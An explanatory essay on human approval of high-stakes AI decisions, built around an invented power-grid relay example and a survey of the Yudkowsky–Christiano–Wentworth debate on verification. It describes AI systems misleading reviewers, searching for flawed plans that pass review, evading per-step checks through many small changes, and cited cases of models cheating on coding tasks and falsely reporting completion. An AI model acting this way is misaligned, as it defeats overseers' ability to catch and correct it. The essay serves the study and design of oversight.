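# Human review of high-stakes decisions by AI systems when the reviewers cannot fully understand them

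## What it means to review an AI system's decision

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements by which people can examine, refuse, stop or reverse what the system does. The problem is older than AI, and engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery in cockpits, factories and nuclear plants. It has become more pressing because many AI systems now work as agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps with little direction and can delete files, send money or expose private data. A common safeguard against the worst of these actions is an approval stage, where an action may not go ahead until a named person or body has agreed to it. European law already requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

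Human approval of an AI system's actions is easy to justify when reviewers know the work better than the system does. It is harder to justify when a proposed action has low comprehensibility, which is the degree to which a reviewer can grasp what the action is, why the system chose it and what it will cause. Reviewers may then approve an action they should have refused (a false acceptance) or refuse one they should have approved (a false rejection). They could avoid every false acceptance by refusing everything, or every false rejection by approving everything, so review is useful only if it separates good proposals from bad ones better than either policy would.

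A reviewer who rejects every AI decision they cannot follow may reject good ones. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) argues that dismissing AI solutions in advance because nobody thoroughly understands them would waste much of what the systems can do. Its example is the 37th move of the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was unintelligible at the time but looked ingenious in retrospect. The stakes in this example were low, though, as a bad move could have lost only a game, and the result was known within hours.

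### A power grid, and what counts as catastrophic

In this invented example, an AI system proposes new settings for all two thousand relays that protect the lines of a regional power grid. A relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. Its settings include how much current counts as a fault and how long to wait before opening the breaker. The waits matter because the breaker nearest the fault should open first; if a distant one opens as well, districts unaffected by the fault lose power. Engineers normally calculate these settings using rules they can explain to one another. With the proposed settings, fewer customers lose power in simulations of past faults. The grid operator's engineers can read every number, but they cannot say why the combination works, and some of the numbers break their rules of thumb.

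Bad settings could sit harmlessly in the relays for years. If a storm then took out one line, its load would shift to the neighbouring lines, and relays that are too sensitive could disconnect those lines one after another until the region lost power in midwinter. Relays that respond too slowly could let fault currents wreck transformers, which can take many months to replace.

For the purpose of review, a decision is catastrophic if its failure would harm very many people at once and the harm could not be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a much stricter standard. It distinguishes disasters from which civilisation recovers from permanent losses such as extinction, and argues that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of a permanent loss. The blackout is recoverable by that standard, but the deaths it caused cannot be undone, which makes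 it irreversible enough for the person who approves the settings.

### Before, during and after

The usual term for a person's role in an AI system's decisions, "human in the loop", doesn't specify much about that role. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", is too vague to mean anything in practice. The paper repeats a better question from older research on automation: does the machine act unless someone stops it, or does it wait for an instruction to act?

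*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies approval in advance as a "gate" and watching with the power to interrupt as a "switch". With a gate, the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. With a switch, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, change or override the result. If the person fell asleep, a process with a gate would stop, while one with a switch would go ahead. A system that offers thirty seconds for a veto before it acts therefore has a switch, even if its screen looks like a request for approval.

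Auditing happens after decisions have taken effect. Someone reads the logs each day or each week and corrects how the system will behave in future, too late to change the decisions already logged. If a batch of decisions is held for a week and takes effect only after someone has checked it, that check is not an audit.

Baum and Laux add a further form, in which people set limits on a system's actions before it runs. Their example is the emergency braking of a self-driving car. No driver can intervene in time, but a driver may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the brakes engage. Similarly, a relay on the grid opens a breaker within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve or veto. The grid's engineers can approve the relay settings beforehand, but they cannot review them again during a storm. A single approval therefore acts both as a gate for the settings and as an advance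 limit on every breaker that later opens or fails to open.

Authors define "control" and "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, and use "oversight" mostly for later review and for governance. More commonly, "oversight" covers both. They argue that review after the fact is limited mainly by whether anyone can reverse the action. A bank that discovers a fraud in time can cancel the payment. An audit after a regional blackout can't undo the harm, though it might keep another operator from repeating the mistake, and the prospect of an audit gives managers a reason to be careful.

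Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve every decision is not always the strongest arrangement. In their view, someone who approves without judgement oversees nothing, and a prepared monitor who can stop the system may protect people better. That seems right for harms that build up slowly enough for the monitor to catch. In a cascade that is over in minutes, careless approval and attentive monitoring may be about equally useless.

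### One reviewer or an institution

One person can review a decision, but institutional review is oversight by an organisation with set procedures, divided roles and the authority to refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across people and organisations, that is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper distinguishes at least three layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer watches many cases for a slow decline in performance and retrains the system. A compliance officer, working from patients' reports, can order that retraining. An AI company can also bring in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of an employee.

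Dividing the roles also lets someone review the process from some distance. A person whose approval the process needs is part of that process, as Baum and Laux put it, and may be badly placed to criticise it. For example, a protection engineer with a deadline before the storm season could benefit from a safety board that has no deadline.

But checks do not simply add up. A common-cause failure is a single weakness that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. If the engineer, a second team and the safety board all rely on the same simulator, one flaw in the simulator defeats all of them. Lack of understanding can be a weakness of exactly this kind. Human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to recognise them, Manheim and Homewood observe, and further review helps only with fallibility. (This is slightly too strong,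 since a reviewer with different training might supply what the others lack. It holds when nobody available has the knowledge.)

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a parallel argument about public institutions. A central bank may reason in ways that outsiders find opaque, but it still answers to a legislature that can evaluate monetary policy, so other checks remain when one is weak. Rost argues that when the overseen party far exceeds its overseers in ability, all the checks weaken together because each relies on the overseers' capacity to judge its performance independently. Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligence, but the same problem can arise with much less capable systems. If board members cannot explain the relay settings, adding more such members does not make the review proportionally safer.

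### Four ways of failing to understand

Engineers who say they do not understand the new settings could mean any of four things, and the help they need depends on which one they mean.

The proposal itself may be too complex to understand. Two thousand settings interact, and a correct account of why they work together might involve more dependencies than anyone can hold in mind. Rost calls this incomprehensibility, meaning that a human mind cannot follow the reasoning even with full access to it. A 200-page court judgment is not incomprehensible in this sense, because a diligent reader could in principle get through it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the limit as an impossibility result: advanced AIs will make some decisions whose explanations people would not understand. This leaves open how many such decisions there will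 be and whether relay settings would be among them. Opening up the system does not help, because the limit is the reader's ability to follow the reasoning. Breaking the proposal into parts small enough to check might help, and so might using other machines to assist with the judging. Methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors at the task are called scalable oversight. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them.

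Alternatively, the settings may rest on a reason that any engineer would understand at once if they could see it. Rost calls this opacity, an engineering problem that better tools for inspecting models may solve. The most convenient clue is a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before it answers or acts. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that such text does not always reflect what drove an agent's actions. Reviewers may not know at the outset which problem they have. If the engineers search for the reason behind the settings and fail, their tools may be poor, or there may be no reason simple enough for a person to understand.

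Even a perfect explanation of the settings would not tell the engineers what happens when a storm takes down four lines while the neighbouring region is short of power. That depends on facts about the world that the AI system may not know either. Similarly, programmers can test a change that an AI system makes to a complex program, but Manheim and Homewood note that even the people actively developing such a program often do not understand what a change will affect. People have to learn these effects by trying changes where a mistake would do little harm. On the grid, engineers can start with a few lines, hard limits and an easy way to restore the old settings. Staged deployment means giving a system wider use or more authority in steps, each of which depends on the results of the last. In the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner describes this approach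 for the energy industry, with people always in the loop at the start and a plan to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. However, a year without major disturbances on the grid mainly shows how the system performs under those conditions, so it is weak grounds for confidence about a crisis.

Lastly, reviewers may understand each item but have too many to review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty exceeds expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Reviewers with too much to approve develop approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion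 even when other evidence contradicts it. Their review can get worse unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation".

Explanations make an overload of review requests worse because they give reviewers more to read. Reviewers need fewer and better-chosen requests. Limits on the AI system can make most actions safe without review, or reviewers can study a sample closely. Bodkin and colleagues propose a form of sampling called the comprehension audit, an independent oral test of whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, with the work on hold if they fail. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that meaningful oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. The volume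 of requests hardly matters if the grid operator changes its relay settings once a year, but it may be the whole problem if the AI system proposes new settings every hour as demand shifts.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and work out what a person must have in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

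- Causal power. The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access. The person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control. The person can decide on any available course and follow through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
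- Fitting intentions. The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests, and has no rival motive that gets in the way.

Reviewers' limited understanding first affects their epistemic access, but they may still meet this condition because it requires sufficient rather than complete knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose own conditions are usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome, also deny that anyone must understand every internal computation. An engineer who cannot explain why the settings work may still know that they cleared every fault in the simulator. The dispute is over whether such knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues do not settle it, because they deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague so that it can fit different contexts.

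The engineers keep some causal power because they can still reject the whole package. They can no longer repair it, because they do not know which of the two thousand numbers to change or what else a change would disrupt. Their self-control is reduced mainly by the volume of work, and only a little by its difficulty.

Sterz and colleagues mention that not understanding a system can affect even a reviewer's intentions. People who have to justify overriding a system may hold back when they believe they have no good explanation to offer. For example, an engineer may feel uneasy about the proposed settings even though a simulation of them was favourable. Because nobody understands the proposal, the engineer can't give an argument for the unease, and it is easier to approve the settings.

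Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, if the engineers lack epistemic access, they are not morally responsible for the outcome, even though they signed off on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to give humans control.

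### Little practice

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is dangerous and the grid's engineers review two hundred a year. They will see a dangerous one about every five years, and they may not find out that it was dangerous, because bad settings show their effects only in certain storms. Meanwhile, each approval that ends well makes the engineers more confident that approving is safe.

Rarity also seems to make people worse at detection. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets were present half the time and 30% when they were present 1% of the time. These rates don't apply to grid engineers, who judge plans rather than search pictures, but the engineers plausibly also miss more problems when problems are rare.

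Automation further reduces reviewers' practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues see emerging evidence of this with AI agents. Engineers who worked out relay settings by hand learned which numbers needed particular care. After ten years of AI proposals, their successors will be reviewing a kind of plan they have never made.

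## Can people judge a plan they could not have made?

People often approve work they could not have done themselves, as when a patient consents to an operation or a city council buys a bridge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that this stops working when the plan comes from a sufficiently capable AI system, however careful the reviewers are. He was writing about a system that could kill everyone, and about a "pivotal act", a single large action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Parts of his argument also apply to much weaker systems, including the one that proposed the relay settings.

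### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that a system smarter than its reviewers in some domain considers options they never think of, so they cannot go through everything it considered. On the grid, they could not do this even for an ordinary optimiser. If each of the two thousand relays had only ten plausible settings, the possible combinations would number a one followed by two thousand zeros. Reviewers would have to examine the alternatives to confirm that a plan is the best one, but they can check whether it is safe by looking at the plan itself. This step of the argument therefore also has to assume that the danger lies in something the reviewers have never imagined and so don't know to look for. A list of forbidden settings would not protect the grid against such a danger, because it covers only the mistakes somebody thought to include.

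He turns next to consequences. A plan takes effect in a world that people know only in part, so they cannot tell from inspecting the plan whether its results will be good. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct design, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they do not know. They could, however, switch it on and feel the air. The step needs the premise that nobody can safely try the plan first, or that a safe trial would reveal little about the case that matters. (How much people can learn from early, survivable failures is a separate dispute.)

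Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on why an AI would be useful. People would want it to carry out a pivotal act because they cannot do so themselves. The AI must then know something they don't, if only that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Reviewers who lack this knowledge cannot work out everything the sequence will do. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than they are in that domain. In his view, human review cannot make a plan safe to use if the plan is powerful enough to matter.

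The conclusion that people cannot judge a plan they could not have made depends on two premises that are open to doubt. The first is that reviewers still lack the crucial knowledge after they have seen the plan. The plan might supply that knowledge, as a mathematical proof does for its readers. The second is that reviewers must foresee all the plan's effects. An engineer who cannot predict everything a new relay setting will do may still be able to rule out a regional blackout.

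Finally, Yudkowsky adds that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to mislead people, including about how capable it is. Its behaviour under inspection is then poor evidence. This requires a system with some reason to mislead and a good enough model of its reviewers to succeed. The rest of the argument requires neither, because an optimiser with no tendency to deceive could still produce settings with effects that nobody foresaw. Reviewers would catch some of those bad settings by ordinary diligence, but they are much less likely to catch settings that the system picked to get past them.

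### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, called the claim that people couldn't verify such plans probably wrong and "clearly overconfident". He wrote that in practical research and development, checking a solution is "much, much easier" than producing one "in virtually every domain".

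People can clearly check some answers they could not have produced. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, observes that a team needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check that the site works. Christiano extended the claim to physics, where confirming that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is far easier than inventing it. He also thinks a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they could not have come up with.

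These examples differ in how much the check covers. Once someone has confirmed a factorisation, nothing remains to check. A website that works for its visitors may still leak their passwords. The relay settings are more like the website. The engineers have confirmed that the settings work on simulated faults, but they worry about everything the simulations did not cover.

Christiano does not believe people can check everything. A footnote to his reply lists difficulties he takes seriously. One, close to Yudkowsky's own point, is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, in ways so unfamiliar that they would miss the tampering even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. Another is that some bad actions have no consequences people can recognise for many years. Christiano is still optimistic, partly because he expects AI systems to contribute usefully to research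 before they become catastrophically dangerous, and thinks it very unclear whether they will understand much about the world that people don't. If he is right, people will at first review plans from systems whose knowledge resembles their own.

### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists spend much of their time on a class of problems called NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking does seem to be easier than solving within that class, but the class leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check, so the pattern may not hold in general.

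Wentworth's counterexample is a case where generation is easier than verification. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes running, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that hard borderline cases don't make checking hard in general. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy too, he wrote, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. A reviewer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. In the same way, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can "just send it back".

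The grid's engineers could send back any settings they cannot follow and ask for a set that keeps to their rules of thumb, though it would perform somewhat worse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse the checkable plans are. Yudkowsky claims they would be weak, but neither he nor Christiano gives an estimate. For relays, the difference might be a few extra outages a year. If only an incomprehensible plan could solve a problem, reviewers who sent back every plan they could not follow would never solve it.

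Wentworth answered that the halting example matters because a verifier must cope with any program, including one an adversary chose because it seems clear and is not. The reviewer would not send that program back, because it would not look borderline. He added that people find papers easier to review than to write only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful probability of detecting fraud. That seems right for ordinary work, where an employer can make good the loss and stop using the system, but wrong for a decision whose failure nobody can undo.

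They came closest to agreement over software security. Both accept that writing secure software is easier than verifying that an arbitrary piece of software is secure. Christiano says this is because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere, while the defender has to look everywhere. But if someone correctly claims to have found a flaw, other people can usually verify it, if necessary by watching the attack succeed. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people overlook subtle bugs in a large program but can judge much more easily whether a suspected bug is real once someone points it out. Christiano and Leike therefore want AI systems to look for the flaws.

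Another participant objected that confirming one flaw after another never shows that no flaws remain. This objection is serious when a wrong decision could be catastrophic. Reviewers who approve the relay settings are accepting that no plausible storm would make those settings cause a blackout. No number of harmless storms would prove this, because another storm could still cause one.

The exchange produced a testable question, which is whether flaws that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out are common. If they are, Christiano is wrong about an important class of cases. He asked for examples. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, and he suggested looking at a contest for obfuscated code. Christiano answered that people can search for problems that take ten or a hundred hours to notice,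 or that only experts can evaluate. He had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

### Telling sound proposals from flawed ones

Leike proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that people could build an AI system just good enough to help with alignment research and let it develop better techniques, rather than solve alignment once and for all. The plan depends on whether people can tell the system's good proposals from its bad ones, and Wentworth and Christiano argued over this in the comments.

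Wentworth objected that optimising a system to produce proposals that look promising to reviewers automatically optimises it to fool them too. Christiano thought the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, people can recognise far more than they can invent, but in some other fields everything rests on complicated judgements and checking is not much easier than inventing. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth agreed that fields differ. He thought checking is easy in mathematics and physics because people there have found robust definitions of the things they care about, while alignment has none yet for the things that matter most.

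He also offered a counting argument. Among all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a human evaluator like good alignment proposals. Actually being good is an additional, complicated constraint, and in a space this large each such constraint shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. In another participant's illustration, 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, so only about one promising text in 10³⁰ is correct, and selecting more strongly for texts that look promising will not find it.

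Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors, who would then almost never write anything both persuasive and correct. Human authors plainly do better than that. The reviewers' risk depends on how often a given author produces a flawed document, which a count of flawed documents does not measure because authors do not pick documents at random. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, which gives them reasons to trust a proposal beyond how it looks. An AI's thinking may be so different from ours that it would find it easier to fake reasoning people can follow than to actually reason that way. Christiano said that the quality of the evaluation must surely matter, even when it is imperfect. They agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement and did not pursue it further.

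Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people without AI assistance will never accept a bad proposal. They may reject many good ones, since the system can always produce more. He thought this claim was unlikely to hold, though it might for the first useful systems. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was generally optimistic about it.

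Wei Dai, another participant, worried that people are too easily convinced, and pointed to philosophy and cryptography. He guessed that designing AES, a very widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and even so nobody could prove AES secure. Christiano insisted that recognising a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because Dai included the effort of learning to judge ciphers. Now that cryptographers have spent decades collecting attacks, checking a new cipher takes fairly little effort. Reviewers of a new kind of AI plan have no such collection, and the grid engineers' century of experience is with settings that people worked out by hand.

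### Two meanings of "verify"

Some of this disagreement is about the word "verify". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers the keyboard, refrigerator and water bottle in his house. He expects that if he researched any of them closely, he would usually find it bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed desk and screen give him a sore neck hours later, and it takes him a while to work out why. He concludes that buyers cannot verify most of what they buy.

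A commenter objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim from Christiano's. Christiano says that verification is easier than generation, so a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against his claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Wentworth is mostly asking whether verification is good enough to rely on. Checking relay settings can be a thousand times easier than devising them and still be too hard to do well enough.

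Wentworth's standard is the relevant one for catastrophic decisions. He argues in the same discussion that if people's survival depends on a property they cannot verify, that property alone can rule out delegation, even if everything else is easy to verify. The properties he suggests include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI. Another commenter replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, and that people can test for some of them and learn about the system from each test. Such tests can lower the risk considerably without showing that the system is free of strategic deception.

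The two sides also disagree about facts, mainly about which fields are easy to check. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes a middle position. He argues that alignment research is easier to evaluate when people can check it by experiment or formal methods than when it is purely conceptual. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is more worried. He argues that people have a ground truth, and can fix the problems they find, when they can read a record of what a system did and judge it directly, but that they cannot reliably get that ground truth when the system is smarter than they are. A more careful definition of "verify" would not settle these factual questions, nor would it settle whether AI systems will soon know important things that people don't, or how much people lose by insisting on plans they can check.

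### When review lowers the risk

Suppose that reviewers are imperfect, as everyone in this debate accepts. Whether they still lower the risk depends on two rates. One is the false-acceptance rate, here the share of disastrous plans that they approve. The other is the share of good plans that they approve. Bayes' rule connects these to the odds of disaster, meaning the chance that a plan is disastrous divided by the chance that it is not:

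odds after approval = odds before review × (false-acceptance rate ÷ acceptance rate for good plans)

Suppose 1% of proposed plans are disastrous, and reviewers reject 80% of those and 10% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are disastrous, and the reviewers approve 20 of them. They also approve 8,910 of the 9,900 good plans, so about 0.22% of approved plans are disastrous, down from 1% of proposed plans. The table compares these reviewers with others.

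| Reviewers | Refuse, of disastrous plans | Refuse, of good plans | Approve, out of 10,000 | Disastrous plans among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 100 (1%) |
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 8,930 | 20 (0.22%) |
| Indiscriminate | 80% | 80% | 2,000 | 20 (1%) |
| Misled | 10% | 30% | 7,020 | 90 (1.28%) |

Indiscriminate reviewers reject good and bad plans at the same rate, so an approved plan is as dangerous as an unreviewed one. They prevent 80 disasters, but they also block the same proportion of useful work, and the operator could get the same result by rejecting plans at random. The misled reviewers make approved plans more dangerous than unreviewed ones. This could happen if they distrust unfamiliar plans and the bad plans look conventional.

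Even discerning reviewers may not be good enough. A disaster rate of 0.22% means that about one approved plan in 450 ends in disaster. If the grid operator wanted no more than one in a million, and the reviewers still approved 90% of good plans, they could approve only about one in every 11,000 disastrous plans. Reviewers can have a large advantage over the designer, in Christiano's sense, and still fall far short of that standard.

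Review can also make disastrous proposals more common, because an operator who trusts the reviewers may let the AI system attempt more ambitious plans. With the discerning reviewers, the entire benefit of review disappears if the share of disastrous proposals rises from 1% to about 4.3%.

### Searching for a plan that passes

The false-acceptance rate, treated as fixed so far, can rise if a system chooses which flawed plan the reviewers see. Suppose that any given flawed plan has only a 5% chance of passing stricter reviewers, and that a system can search 50 flawed plans for one that would pass. The chance that all 50 would fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one would pass is about 92%. If the system finds and submits that plan, the effective false-acceptance rate is about 92%. If the reviewers approve 90% of good plans, the ratio in the formula is then slightly above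 one, and their approval no longer lowers the risk.

With better reviewers, it takes a longer search to find a flawed plan that passes review, but the search can still succeed. If each flawed plan had a 0.5% chance of passing, a search through 50 of them would have about a 22% chance of finding one that passes, and a search through about 510 would have a 92% chance.

The calculation assumes that whether one plan would pass has no bearing on whether another would, which is not true of real plans. If all 50 contain the same flaw, they may pass or fail together, and the chance of finding one that passes could stay close to 5%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect the work of AI systems to be more alike than that of human researchers, because the systems share weights, training processes and data. That would make a blind search less effective.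 But a system that can predict its reviewers, or that learns from each refusal, might need far fewer than 50 attempts.

Submitting new plans until one passes review does not in itself make the approved plan more likely to be flawed. Suppose an AI system produces plans without regard to the reviewers, and 1% of them are flawed. If the operator keeps submitting plans until the strict reviewers approve one, that plan has about a 0.06% chance of being flawed, the same as if the first plan submitted had passed. Repeated attempts do matter when the system searches specifically for flawed plans that will pass, or when hardly any of its plans are sound. If 99% of its plans were flawed, about 85% of those that passed the same reviewers would be flawed too. Wentworth's counting argument holds only for this last case, where the problem is too hard for the AI as well and most of the plans that pass review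 contain mistakes nobody noticed.

Training can carry out such a search even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider AI systems that do alignment research without trying to sabotage it. Training on human feedback makes these systems' work look correct to human judges. On tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some will also be unlike human errors. For instance, an AI system running an experiment might give a file a name that could let the model being tested recognise the test, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. People can still catch many of the errors that current models make. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5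 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. They expect errors to become harder to catch as the tasks become harder to check.

Honest mistakes can get past experts as well. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. But Kempe did not choose his mistake to survive review. Reviewers' past success at catching honest mistakes is therefore a reasonable guide to how well they will catch future ones, and more time or a second reader should help. One participant in the exchange about Leike's proposal noted that when people evaluate one another's ideas, they implicitly assume that a proposal may contain mistakes but that its author probably did not select it to look secure while being insecure.

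The same record provides little evidence about plans optimised to pass review. If reviewers catch 80% of ordinary mistakes, optimisation favours mistakes like the 20% they miss. A second reviewer then helps only by catching what the first misses, and only until the optimisation accounts for both. Explaining a refusal helps an honest designer repair the plan, but it can also guide a search towards a flaw that the reviewers will not see.

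## Choosing which decisions need approval and arranging the checks

An AI system that helps to run a large organisation might take 10,000 actions a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 333 hours, which is a day's work for about 42 people. Reviewing 1% of the actions would take three hours and twenty minutes, so one person could do it and have time left for the hard cases. Someone therefore has to decide which actions need approval. If an operator requires approval for everything but employs only three reviewers, the reviewers will have about nine seconds for each action and will have to choose for themselves which ones to read.

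### Sorting actions

An operator can sort actions by how much damage they could do, whether anyone could reverse them, how new they are and how much time there is to decide. Damage here means the worst plausible result, because even very dangerous actions usually end well. An action is reversible if someone can undo it before the harm occurs. An engineer can restore an old relay setting in minutes, but may not know it needs restoring until a storm has caused a blackout. An action is new to the extent that it differs from those whose results the operator has seen. The time available limits which checks are possible.

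On the power grid, the sorting might look like this:

| Proposed action | Worst plausible damage | Reversible in time? | Precedent | Time to decide | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a simulation | Wasted computing time | Yes | Thousands of runs | Any | Goes ahead |
| Change one relay on a rural line | A few hundred homes lose power | Usually | Hundreds of similar changes | Days | One engineer approves |
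| Change all two thousand relays | Regional blackout | No | None | Months | Several separate checks, then a rollout in stages |
| Disconnect a district to stop a cascade | Tens of thousands of people lose power | Partly | A few emergencies | Seconds or minutes | Goes ahead within limits that people approved earlier |

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends sorting actions into three levels of risk. The system carries out low-risk actions by itself, a person confirms medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence, and high-risk actions need independent verification.

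The operator should not let the AI system assign levels to its own actions. A system that misses a danger when it makes a plan will probably miss it again when it labels the plan. A separate, simpler program can sort commands by how many relays they would change, on which lines and by how much. It can send any command it does not recognise to the strictest level.

Reviewers can stop only the disastrous actions that the sorting rules send them. If the rules send them 95% of disastrous actions and they refuse 80% of those, they stop 76% of all disastrous actions. Even perfect reviewers would stop only 95%, because they would never see the rest.

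To look for such mistakes, the operator can have someone check a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review. Checking twenty a day would take forty minutes and cover 7,300 actions a year. If the checker finds no mistakes in a whole year, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 7,300, by a common statistical rule of thumb. The system took about 3.6 million unreviewed actions that year, so nearly 1,500 of them might have needed review. Sampling finds common sorting mistakes but can easily miss rare ones, any of which could cause a disaster.

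### Disasters made of small steps

Suppose the grid operator lets the AI system lower the current at which a relay trips by up to 2% at a time without approval. Each reduction is harmless on its own. But after 35 reductions of 2%, none of them reviewed, the relay trips at about half its original current (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49) and may disconnect a healthy line when evening demand is high.

Training alone could produce this pattern by rewarding the system for finishing quickly when approval takes days. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that checks on single steps can miss risk that accumulates over a long interaction, and recommends judging the whole sequence of steps.

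For the relays, this means measuring every change from the settings engineers last approved, not from yesterday's settings. With a limit of 5% on the total, the third reduction of 2% would need approval. The operator also has to add up changes across relays, because a tiny change of 1% is large for the grid when it is made to every relay at once.

Running totals cover only the quantities that somebody thought to add up. A relay change, planned maintenance on a neighbouring line and a muted alarm could together cause a blackout, even if each is within the limit for its own category. Engineers can catch some of these combinations by periodically reviewing the whole grid and asking whether they would approve its present state if someone proposed it today. But reviewing two thousand settings is slow and difficult, and the operator hoped to need such reviews less often.

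### Who proposes, who approves and who can refuse

The AI system should be able to propose actions but have no means of authorising them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends keeping authorisation entirely outside the model and recording the evidence behind each action and the rule that allowed it. On the grid, a separate program would hold the passwords that change relay settings, and it would send new settings only after an engineer had signed. If the AI system held the passwords and was merely told to ask first, the approval stage would work only as long as the system followed that instruction.

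The approver should be a named person or body who knows the subject and is not the one who would lose most from a delay. More people can have the power to refuse. A control-room operator may lack the authority to approve two thousand relay settings but may know that one of the power lines behaves oddly in frost, and should be able to stop the process until someone has investigated.

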